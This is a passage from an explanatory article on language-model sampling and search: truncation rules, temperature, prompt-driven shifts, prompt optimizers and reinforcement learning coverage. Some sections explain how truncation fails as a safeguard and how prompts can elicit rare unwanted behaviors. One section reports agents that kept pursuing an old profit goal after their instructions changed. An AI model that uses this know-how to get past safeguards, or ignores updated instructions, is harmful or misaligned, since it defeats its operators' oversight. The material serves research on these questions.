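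Real outputs also contain ordinary tokens, and a high temperature makes those less likely. If the output needs A at 20 other positions, it is still about 31 times as likely at temperature 2 as at temperature 1. With 32 such positions, the advantage is gone. With 100, the output is more than 500 million times less likely at temperature 2. Raising the temperature therefore helps find short outputs that depend on a few unlikely tokens, but not long outputs that also have to get every routine step right.

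### Top-k, top-p and min-p

Truncation rules differ in which tokens they keep:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p, then stops.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as probable as the most probable one.

The sampler then divides the probability of each kept token by Z, the total probability of the kept tokens, and sets the probability of every other token to zero.

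In the example, top-k with k = 3 keeps A, B and C. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps A and B, because A alone has probability 0.90 and the two together have 0.97. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 also keeps A and B, because the cutoff is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and C's probability is below it.

| Token | No truncation | Top-k = 3 | Top-p = 0.95 | Min-p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
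| B | 0.07 | 0.070 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three rules, the output that needs D three times has zero probability, so it would never appear, however many samples were drawn. Needing D even once would be enough to exclude it.

Truncation also makes the surviving texts more likely. If the example's distribution recurred at 100 positions, top-p would multiply the probability of every surviving text by (1/0.97)¹⁰⁰, or about 21. A small search benefits because it wastes fewer samples on texts that go wrong at some point.

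Top-k with k = 1 and sampling in the limit of temperature zero both always take the most probable token. Temperature zero is therefore also a hard limit, the strictest possible, on which tokens can be sampled.

### The order of the two steps

A sampler that applies temperature first truncates the already reshaped distribution, so the number of tokens it keeps depends on the temperature. In the example, top-p = 0.95 and min-p = 0.05 happen to keep the same number:

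| Temperature, applied first | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |

If the sampler truncates before applying temperature, it keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Two people using identical settings can therefore have different sets of possible outputs if their software applies the two steps in different orders.

*Min-k Sampling* (2026) shows the effect with the prompt "The capital of France is". Its rule keeps only "Paris" at both temperature 1 and temperature 5, while other rules let in varying amounts of noise. The readmitted tokens can harm quality. *Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with a post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, top-p's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell by 34.06% between temperature 1 and temperature 2. The win rate of the paper's alternative rule, which limits how random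 the kept set can be, fell by 3.78%.

The benefit of truncation depends on both the model and the temperature. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), the gain from min-p with Llama-3.1-8B was about ten times as large at temperature 1.3 as at 0.7. With Qwen2.5-7B, min-p had no clear benefit at any temperature tested.

### Why developers remove the tail

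Long texts sampled without truncation often become incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p, attributes this to an "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens. According to the paper, the number of reasonable next tokens varies between one and about a thousand, so top-p lets the number of tokens it keeps vary too.

Training can make a model's probabilities for these tokens inaccurate. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) explain that the training loss on a word that occurs grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero. The model therefore learns to give every word a little probability. The paper describes the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one, and truncation as an attempt to remove the uniform part.

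An odd word can make the text after it worse. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. When its predictions are mixed with a uniform distribution, the model soon produces a word that never followed the previous four in its training data. It then has no good statistics for what comes next, and the text becomes incoherent.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a high enough threshold removes every token that the true distribution would never produce. The argument takes four steps:

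1. Suppose the model never gives a token less than e^(−δ) times its true probability.
2. All tokens other than some token i then receive at least e^(−δ) × (1 − the true probability of i) between them.
3. Probabilities add up to one, so the model can overestimate i by at most 1 − e^(−δ).
4. A token with a true probability of zero therefore gets at most 1 − e^(−δ), and a rule that keeps only tokens above this value excludes it.

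If δ = 0.05, meaning that the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than about 5%, the threshold is 0.049. In the example, it keeps A and B but removes C, whose true probability could be zero but could also be about 0.03. Finlayson and colleagues stress that any such threshold also discards some valid tokens.

The guarantee requires a very accurate model. If the model gives even one token half its true probability, the threshold has to be 0.5. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.0009 for their method, which the proof would justify only for a model that never underestimates any token's probability by more than about 0.1%. At practical settings, truncation is a rule of thumb that lets some bad tokens through and removes some good ones.

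Some of a model's errors come from its architecture. It computes scores for a large vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent every possible distribution over tokens. Finlayson and colleagues use the geometry of this restriction to identify some improbable tokens that must be valid, and their sampler can keep those while rejecting more probable ones. It did better than ordinary thresholds in pilot tests on fairly predictable text.

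### Which whole texts disappear

Someone with access to the model's probabilities can easily check whether a truncation rule rules out a particular text by going through it token by token. If the rule excludes any token at its position, the sampler can never produce that text.

The excluded tokens are often sensible. GPT-2 large, a base model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the second word of a document that starts with "Donald". Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 therefore removes every other word, so the model can no longer begin a document with "Donald Duck". Hewitt and colleagues found the same problem after "My name", where "is" has a probability of 0.96 and "was" is excluded. After "The", the same kind of rule allows more than ten thousand words. Top-p is thus most restrictive where the model is most confident, and at p = 0.95 it can remove a token whose probability is almost 5%.

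*Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (Zhou, Keuper and Fritz, 2024) compared truncation rules with real continuations of 593 sentence openings from the English Wikipedia. The cut-off needed to keep every next word found in those continuations differed drastically between openings, and no single setting suited them all.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures how often truncation excludes the token a human writer chose. Top-k excludes roughly 18% of these tokens at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50, and top-p = 0.9 excludes about 8%. Rules based on a minimum probability exclude fewer, but even the best of them excludes 4–5%.

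These exclusions compound over a whole text. If each token of human writing had an independent 8% chance of being excluded, the sampler could reproduce 19% of 20-token sentences but only about one 100-token paragraph in 4,000. Exclusions probably cluster in unusual passages, so the true rates are likely higher, but the sampler still could not reproduce most human-written pages.

That is weak evidence about whether a search can find the content of those pages, because a model that cannot write a proof in its author's words may still write it in more predictable ones. The token counts do not establish how often truncation removes every correct answer to a problem, which is what matters for a search.

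On CodeContests, Gemma-2B's coverage rose steeply with more samples even though Brown and colleagues had excluded the least likely tokens, so some rare solutions evidently consist of tokens that survive truncation. Resampling the unsolved problems without truncation could show whether it had put any of them out of reach, as long as their solutions are not too rare to turn up.

### Listing every text that survives

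Truncation leaves a set of texts that a computer can in principle list in full, since most positions have only a few surviving tokens. Post-trained models tend to be very confident in their next token, which makes the set smaller still. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, turn this into a search method:

1. Write one text by taking the most probable token each time, and note every position where another token also survived truncation.
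2. Go to the most probable branch not yet explored, take the alternative token there, and complete the text with the most probable tokens.
3. Repeat until no branches are left or the budget runs out.

Each run through the loop explores a new branch, so the method never generates the same text twice. If it follows every branch, it lists exactly the texts that truncated sampling can produce. With a high cut-off, it ran out of branches before reaching its budget of 32 texts per question.

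Listing every answer a truncated model can produce can show that its success probability on a problem is exactly zero, which no number of failed samples can do. Suppose truncation leaves two possible tokens at five positions in the answer and one token everywhere else. The model then has 32 possible answers. If all 32 are wrong, it cannot solve the problem without a change to the prompt or the settings.

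A complete list is infeasible for most long texts. If two tokens survived truncation at each of 1,000 positions, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts. Li and colleagues also save time by abandoning a branch once it repeats ten consecutive tokens of an earlier one. In their tests, over 85% of the abandoned branches would have ended in the same answer as the earlier branch, so the shortcut occasionally loses a different answer.

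They tested a post-trained Qwen model with half a billion parameters on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and measured coverage with eight attempts per task:

| Method | Coverage with 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 33.5% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 48.2% |
| Sampling that excludes tokens with a probability of 5% or less | 47.6% |
| Listing the texts that survive the same cut-off | 52.4% |

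Truncation clearly helped with eight attempts, which would rarely find a solution that appears once in 10,000 samples anyway. But lowering the temperature helped just as much, without making any text impossible.

### The best temperature for a search

Coverage depends fairly regularly on temperature. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, usually drawing about 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak across temperatures. On some questions, the models are right every time at temperature zero and get worse as temperature rises. On others, they are wrong every time at temperature zero, improve up to some positive temperature, and then get worse as random errors spoil the routine steps.

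A search at temperature zero would be misleading for a question of the second sort. Coverage stays at zero for any number of attempts, yet a little randomness may be enough to solve the question. Orly and colleagues found that many such questions are easy.

Since different questions have their highest success rates at different temperatures, a search might do better by mixing temperatures. Suppose two questions each have a success rate of 1% at their own best temperature and almost none at the other's, and the search has 100 samples per question. Splitting the samples evenly between the two temperatures solves each question 39.5% of the time. If a temperature in between gives each question a 0.6% success rate, using it for all 100 samples solves each one 45% of the time. If the rate in between is only 0.4%, it solves each one 33% of the time, so splitting is better.

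Splitting samples between two temperatures usually beats using one compromise temperature only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise, and most questions of similar difficulty don't differ enough for that. The best mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but choosing one temperature to suit the number of samples recovered most of that advantage.

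The number of samples matters because the outcome of a search with K samples is uncertain mainly for questions with a success rate near 1/K, and temperature mostly affects those questions. Orly and colleagues show that these questions span roughly a 20-fold range of difficulty.

These findings suggest that varying the temperature does not uncover many hidden solutions, at least among problems that the models solve once in a few thousand tries. Orly and colleagues warn that success rates are hard to estimate for questions with only a few correct samples, so the results are weaker evidence about outputs that appear once in a million.

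### Sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature favors likely tokens, but not necessarily likely texts. Suppose a model starts a text with X (probability 0.4), which has only one possible continuation, or with Y (0.6), which has three equally likely ones. The text that starts with X is the most probable, at 0.4, and the other three have 0.2 each. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose X less often, so the text that starts with X becomes less likely.

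At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares the first-token probabilities, 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y, and renormalizes, so it picks X 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the four whole texts instead gives 0.16 for the text that starts with X and 0.04 for each of the others, so the X text would appear 57% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable text rarer here because the sampler chooses between X and Y before Y's probability splits among three texts.

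Power sampling, the method of Karan and Du, aims at the distribution over whole texts. Computing it exactly would require the probability of every possible text, so the method makes repeated small changes:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random earlier position and write everything after it again.
3. Compare the probabilities of the old and new versions, each raised to a power (usually 4), and correct for how likely the sampler was to propose each version.
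4. Accept the new version if the comparison favors it. Otherwise, accept it only with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. After ten such attempts, add the next block.

This procedure takes nearly nine times as many tokens as generating the text once. On the MATH500 problems, it raised the single-answer accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Low temperature alone reached 69.0%, so most of the gain came from favoring likely tokens, and the procedure added about six points more.

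Power sampling cannot make an impossible text possible, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero, but it can make rare texts much rarer. A text that was 1,000 times less probable than another becomes 10¹² times less probable when both probabilities are raised to the fourth power. Karan and Du found that power sampling's coverage exceeded the base model's at small sample counts and matched it at larger ones. The method needed fewer samples to find solutions that ordinary sampling would also have found, and it did not visibly extend what the base model could reach. Talwar and colleagues found that the sampler only approximates its target, which may be part of the reason its coverage held up.

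### Truncation as a safety control

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely, but this limit gives no protection once n is large enough. A setting that makes some outputs impossible therefore seems like an attractive safeguard. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 96% of the time and with "Sure" 4% of the time. With top-p = 0.95, the model never starts with "Sure", however many samples are drawn.

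Whether truncation blocks a harmful answer depends on the exact probabilities and sampling settings, not on how dangerous the answer is. If the model opens with a refusal only 94% of the time, top-p keeps "Sure" as a possible opening. At temperature 2, a 96% chance of opening with a refusal falls to 83%, so top-p applied afterwards keeps both openings. Even when truncation removes "Sure", the model may start with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway.

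A text can be very rare without containing a rare token. Suppose a harmful answer requires one particular sequence of 20 choices, each between two equally likely tokens. It appears only about once in a million samples, but none of the usual cut-offs removes it, because every token in it has a probability of 0.5. Yet top-p = 0.95 can remove a correct proof that appears once in 25 samples, because the proof needs a single token with a probability of 0.04.

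Truncation can even make such a harmful text more common, because it raises the probability of every text that survives. In the earlier example, with 100 positions and a kept share of 0.97 at each, the text's probability rose 21-fold. Over 1,000 positions, it would rise more than a trillionfold. These figures apply to individual texts. Harmful answers as a group become more likely only if truncation removes a smaller share of them than of other answers.

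Truncation loses more useful outputs as the search grows. Excluding solutions that appear once in 10,000 samples loses almost nothing when a developer draws eight samples, but a developer who draws 100,000 is looking for those solutions. A cut-off strict enough to remove many rare harms would therefore be most limiting for the searches that go furthest from typical behavior.

Zhou and colleagues note that users often choose truncation parameters themselves, after a few tries, to balance variety against quality. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix the setting, but anyone who has a copy of the weights can turn truncation off. A safety test that uses truncation may find no harmful outputs because the cut-off made them impossible. In that case, the result does not apply to someone who samples without truncation.

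A user who cannot change the settings can still change the prompt. A token that the cut-off removes after one prompt may be the most likely token after a different prompt.

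## How prompts and contexts move the distribution

The factor-of-n bound compares best-of-n with single draws from the same model under the same prompt. Changing the prompt changes the base distribution, so an output that was rare may become common. For example, when asked for a poem about the sea, a model will almost never write a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but it usually will when asked for that proof. Selection plays no part in this difference because each output is a single draw.

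### Context as evidence

Bayes' rule describes how a context changes the odds between two kinds of text, here called rare and ordinary:

odds after the context = odds before × (probability of the context in rare texts ÷ its probability in ordinary texts)

Suppose the rare kind of text starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The context consists of ten sentences, each twice as likely in a rare text as in an ordinary one, given the sentences before it. Together they multiply the odds of the rare kind by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises its probability to about 9%. Ten more such sentences raise it to about 99%.

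Best-of-1,000 sampling with a perfect verifier would also reach about 9%, the same gain of about 10 bits. Each further bit would require doubling the number of samples, whereas here it takes only one more sentence of evidence.

A single prompt has a bound like the quantilizer's. Let P(s) be the probability that the model would have written the prompt s itself, and P(y) the probability that it would write y next, averaged over everything it might have written first. Since s is only one of the texts that could precede y, P(y) is at least P(s) × P(y | s). The prompt can therefore make y at most 1/P(s) times as likely as this average. But ten sentences can easily have a surprisal of several hundred bits, so the bound allows far larger gains than any practical amount of sampling could achieve. Typing the prompt avoids the roughly 1/P(s) samples a search would need, on average, to find it.

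Conditioning can also replace selection. A reply under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a model whose training data include recorded rewards. A developer could ask this model for outputs with a reward in the top 5% and get a quantilizer without filtering anything. The post itself describes a weakness of conditioning by prompt, which is that a request for a good person's plan also fits someone who wrongly believes they are good. A context cannot change the odds between two kinds of text that are equally likely to contain it.

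### Can a prompt bring out any behavior?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They treat a model's distribution as a mixture of two components, one that shows some unwanted behavior and one that does not. The unwanted component has a small weight α. Each sentence typical of it multiplies its odds by about e^β or more, where β measures how easily the two components can be told apart. A prompt of about

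(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences then brings the model's average behavior to within ε of the unwanted component's, or closer. The behavior can be as rare as one likes, as long as its weight isn't zero.

They estimated these quantities on Llama 2 models. One of their stand-ins for an unwanted component was a copy trained to be disagreeable. Log(1/α) was between 18 and 30, so the weights ranged from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion, and β was between 5 and 20. For disagreeableness in a post-trained 13-billion-parameter model, log(1/α)/β was about three sentences, similar to the length at which the model's behavior actually changed.

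The theorem also covers best-of-n as a defense, where a scorer picks the best-behaved of n answers. This defense adds only log n to the numerator. With 1,000 answers and β = 20, the prompt needs to be about a third of a sentence longer.

Post-training may make a behavior both rarer and easier to bring out. Wolf and colleagues conjecture this after finding β about five times smaller in a base model than in its post-trained counterpart. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), preference training mostly reweights what a model already does, so behaviors it makes rare keep a small probability that a context can raise. Likewise, some contexts can weaken refusals even after training has made them very likely. *Emergence World* (2026) concludes from this theorem and related results that training and output filters make attacks harder but cannot guarantee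 safety on their own.

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two components, so assuming a mixture doesn't limit the result. The result does depend on the components staying distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the true components from a model, so they used stand-ins. They note that if β shrinks as the prompt gets longer, the required prompt length could grow differently.

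### Long lists of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence accumulates in real contexts. They put up to 128 worked examples before each question, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. In one task, the examples were sentences about finance with swapped sentiment labels, and the model had to learn the new scheme. In others, the examples were yes-or-no questions answered in the voice of a persona that the model rarely adopts, such as one that finds life meaningless.

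As examples were added to the context, the probability of an answer that matched them rose slowly at first, then steeply around 50%, then leveled off. Bayes' rule predicts this shape. Getting from 0.1% to 50% takes as much evidence as getting from 50% to 99.9%, about 10 bits in each case. A formula based on the rule predicted Bigelow and colleagues' held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. A behavior that barely appears after a short context can therefore dominate after a somewhat longer one.

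The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, so the ten-sentence calculation above is optimistic. Suppose one example supplies one bit and the total grows with the square root of the number of examples. Ten examples then supply 3.2 bits, which multiplies the odds by nine. Reaching a factor of 1,024 takes 100 examples. Prompts that shift the model decisively would still exist under this rule, but they could be too long for its context window.

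A good fit to an S-shaped curve doesn't establish what the model is doing internally. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) examines whether learning from context looks more like weighing hypotheses or like copying patterns from recent tokens. Either process could let a context strongly affect the model's behavior, but they might respond differently when the latest part of a long context conflicts with the rest.

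### Random prompts and optimized prompts

A search can vary the prompt as well as the output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model shows a given behavior when it answers the query once. Many of the tested queries had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. In one experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries independently from the same instruction.

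When a search draws prompts from a fixed source like this, its chance of finding the behavior is still bounded. Let p̄ be the average elicitation probability over the source. If the search draws m prompts and n outputs from each, each of the mn outputs shows the behavior with probability p̄, averaged over the choice of prompt. The chance that at least one does is therefore at most mnp̄, even though outputs that share a prompt aren't independent.

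Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces the behavior half the time and the others never do. The average rate across prompts is 0.05%, so the bound on the chance of seeing the behavior in 1,000 outputs is 50%. If you draw 1,000 prompts and sample one answer to each, you find the behavior 39% of the time. If you draw ten prompts and sample 100 answers to each, you find it only 1% of the time, because ten draws usually don't include a prompt that works.

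An optimizer scores prompts, keeps the good ones and writes new ones based on what went wrong. Because the source of its samples changes after every round, mn no longer limits the gain. In the example, an optimizer that gets useful feedback from near misses might find the working prompt within a few rounds and then produce the behavior in half of its attempts. The gain is limited only by the highest probability that any context can give the output.

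Research on that limit borrows from control theory, which studies how inputs steer a system. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if some prompt makes it express a given meaning almost certainly, a much stronger condition than giving that meaning a nonzero probability. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top choice to continue a Wikipedia passage. They succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model had ranked highest. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

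Controlling one token with a prompt is far easier than controlling a long proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and each produces one output if the model always picks its most probable token. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token texts, so ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of them. Most of those texts are gibberish, so this count doesn't show whether a prompt can produce a particular useful text.

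*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies the related question of whether every possible output of a network has an input that produces it. The answer can depend on the network's weights. For example, an attention layer whose value weights are all zero outputs only zeros, whatever its input. The paper uses differential topology, which deals with continuous inputs, so even if every output has such an input, there may be no text that produces it.

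### What prompt optimizers achieve

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built an optimizer that leaves the model's weights alone and rewrites its instructions:

1. Pick a prompt that holds the best score so far on at least one problem.
2. Run it on a few training problems and collect the transcripts, scores and error messages.
3. Have a language model read these and propose a revised prompt.
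4. Keep the revision if it scores better on the same problems, and test it on a separate validation set.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2. Accuracy rose from 38% to 69% on questions that require combining several documents, and from 49% to 59% on the 2025 AIME problems. With a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, the optimizer raised the average by 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7 points using about six times as many attempts, but did better on AIME.

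These gains are small in bits. If the odds of success had risen by the same factor on every question, the gain on the document questions would be 3.6-fold, or just under two bits, and the gain on AIME would be about 0.6 bits. Agrawal and colleagues produced a larger shift by searching for instructions that lowered GPT-5 Mini's AIME score without contradicting the task. One instruction they found mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the usual request. It reduced accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving its answer.

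Prompt optimizers may gain little on strong models. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tried four families of optimizers on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. The model already solved all 60 AIME problems, so its accuracy there could not rise. On 30 very hard exam questions, each of six approaches, including the plain prompt, solved two or three. One optimizer did raise GPT-6's score on a financial task by 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of that gain to instructions that reconstructed the scoring rules. Their samples are small, so they could easily have missed modest improvements.

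They conclude that prompts can fix misunderstandings about format and instructions but can't supply missing knowledge. The mixture picture suggests why. Suppose a model tries induction on 1% of its attempts at a theorem, and succeeds on 1% of those attempts but on only one in a million of the others. Overall, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A prompt that recommends induction can raise this to 1%, but further encouragement can't raise it more, because induction itself works only 1% of the time.

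A prompt can go beyond this if it contributes information. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a specialized chip, with up to ten rounds of corrections. The programs used 4% of the chip's vector capacity on average, 16% when the model could consult technical manuals, and 31% after prompt optimization. But the optimizer could read sections of the manuals chosen to match the error messages, so the gain from optimization doesn't measure what was already likely under the model's distribution. At the extreme, a prompt that contains a proof will make the model likely to produce that proof, even though someone else found it.

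Selecting the highest-scoring prompt partly selects for luck. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), adding mathematical tips to a prompt raised accuracy on AIME training problems from 60% to 66.7% but lowered it on validation problems from 51.1% to 50.2%. According to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), optimized prompts often fail to carry over to other benchmarks or models. However, the prompts Agrawal and colleagues optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points.

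### Prompts too rare to arise in use

Jones and colleagues object to using optimization to look for dangerous behavior because it can find cases "too rare to ever come up in practice". They add that optimizers can miss behaviors by searching the wrong kinds of prompt or getting stuck.

The objection is strongest for strings of odd tokens. If only one particular sequence of ten tokens triggered a behavior, and users typed tokens at random, even trillions of queries would almost certainly never include it. But the chance of triggering a behavior depends on the total probability of all the prompts that have the same effect, and Wolf and colleagues' theory suggests that a few ordinary sentences of the right kind can be enough to trigger it. How often users write such sentences depends on the distribution of their queries.

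Rarity also offers little protection against people who choose their prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model, and a prompt that works can be copied. Likewise, a developer who finds a good system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every user's message) can attach it to every query, so it is no longer rare.

### Contexts that a model builds for itself

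An AI agent on a long task produces much of its own context, and each step it takes becomes evidence about the steps that follow. Suppose an agent's distribution mixes two modes. A careful mode, with a weight of 99.9%, takes a shortcut on 1% of steps. A sloppy mode, with a weight of 0.1%, takes one on half of them. A shortcut multiplies the odds of the sloppy mode by 50, and a proper step roughly halves them:

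| Steps so far | Probability of the sloppy mode | Chance that the next step is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| One shortcut | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Two shortcuts | 71% | 36% |

Individual runs can therefore go badly wrong after an unlucky start. But averaged over all runs, the sloppy mode keeps its 0.1% share however long the runs are, because the probability of a whole run is the product of its steps' probabilities. If nothing from outside enters the context, a long run is a single sample from the original distribution, so the factor-of-n bound applies to choosing the best of n whole runs.

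Ordinary steps also make later ordinary steps more likely. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem about conversations, the model's well-behaved replies likewise count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so a user needs more text to shift the model in a conversation than in a single prompt.

Text from outside changes the average. If someone gives the agent a transcript that already contains two shortcuts, it starts at 71% without any rare event. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment. Agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly.

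The researchers then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The size of the effect may not generalize, because all the models continued from the same drifted run and the effect varied a lot between this task and a simulated emergency room.

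In another test, the agent took the earlier steps itself. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in its original instructions to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too when it reasoned before acting. It isn't clear whether the models that failed to switch overlooked the new instructions or deliberately gave more weight to their own earlier actions.

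*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025), which introduced the trading simulation, measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens. It found evidence that agents become more prone to matching patterns in their context as the context grows. A test with short prompts would miss this, even if it drew thousands of samples from each prompt.

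## Whether reinforcement learning escapes the base model

A prompt shifts a model's output only while it is in the context, but reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the shift lasts. With verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the attempts. Training then updates the weights to make passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely.

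Reinforcement learning bears on the anchor claim because it learns only from the model's own samples. If reward only makes rare solutions more common, a long enough search over the model before reinforcement learning would find the same solutions, but it would miss any new ones that reward had taught. Researchers therefore compare coverage before and after training at large numbers of samples. Many of them call the earlier model the base model even when it has already had some post-training, so "starting model" is a safer name.

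### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, where the starting models were true base models, and on programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples. With 128 samples per problem on Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. Even a trained model that led by nearly 30 points at one sample eventually fell behind.

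A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a starting model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 10.5% to about 45%. With 500 samples per problem, the starting model almost always solves both, while the trained model misses the second about 61% of the time. Yue and colleagues found a similar shift on Minerva, where after training more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of zero.

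Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. On two AIME problems, it was in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model's answers were quite ordinary for the base model. Two problems are too few to establish this in general, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide one rare step.

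Distillation, in which a model learns from text that a stronger model wrote, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had higher coverage than its base model throughout. The test can therefore detect an expansion when new material comes from outside the model.

Some of the lost coverage might be due to decoding. Yue and colleagues sampled both models with top-p = 0.95, which removes every alternative to a token whose probability is above 95%. Such tokens are probably more common after training. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, it still had lower coverage. They left open whether much longer training could eventually overtake the base model.

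### What reweighting can do

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a theoretical reason to expect these results. They prove that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples cannot reach a solution whose probability under the starting model is exactly zero. The model never writes that solution, so training never makes it more likely.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that softmax gives no text a probability of exactly zero, so they also consider solutions with a probability below a small cutoff, such as one in 10,000. Training is unlikely to sample these solutions. A second theorem limits how likely one of them can become after an update, and Wu and colleagues conclude that its probability normally stays negligible.

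The bound is too loose to support that conclusion unless training has barely changed the model. It includes the square root of twice the KL divergence between the current and starting models. With a divergence of 0.01 nats, a moderate reward strength (β = 1 in their formula) and no deliberate exploration, the bound allows a probability of up to 38%. Yue and colleagues, following two earlier recipes, did not penalize the divergence in their main training runs.

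The result on reweighting is more informative. Let c be the starting model's probability of answering a problem correctly. Among all distributions with a given higher success rate, the one closest to the starting model multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Its success rate is

e^β × c ÷ (1 − c + e^β × c)

where β grows with the strength of the reward. If c is one in 10,000 and e^β is 1,000, the success rate becomes about 9%, roughly what best-of-1,000 with a perfect verifier achieves. As β grows without limit, the success rate approaches 100%, and the correct answers keep their relative frequencies. This is the distribution one gets by sampling the starting model until an answer passes.

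Reward can therefore make a very rare solution common, as long as training samples it at least occasionally. Wu and colleagues also show that ideal reweighting never lowers coverage at any number of samples, because the success rate on each problem rises or stays the same.

After real training, models fail on some problems they could solve before, so training must do something other than reweight each problem's answers separately. This is probably because one set of weights serves every problem, so an update that helps with one problem changes the probabilities for others. The same effect might raise the probability of a solution that the model has never sampled, if that solution resembles ones that earned a reward.

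### Gains and losses at thousands of samples

Wu and colleagues counted the problems that each model solved at least once. For a 14-billion-parameter model, they drew 4,096 samples per mathematics problem and 1,024 per problem in other subjects. The starting and trained models solved 2,418 of the same problems. The trained model also solved 8 that the starting model missed, but missed 23 that the starting model solved.

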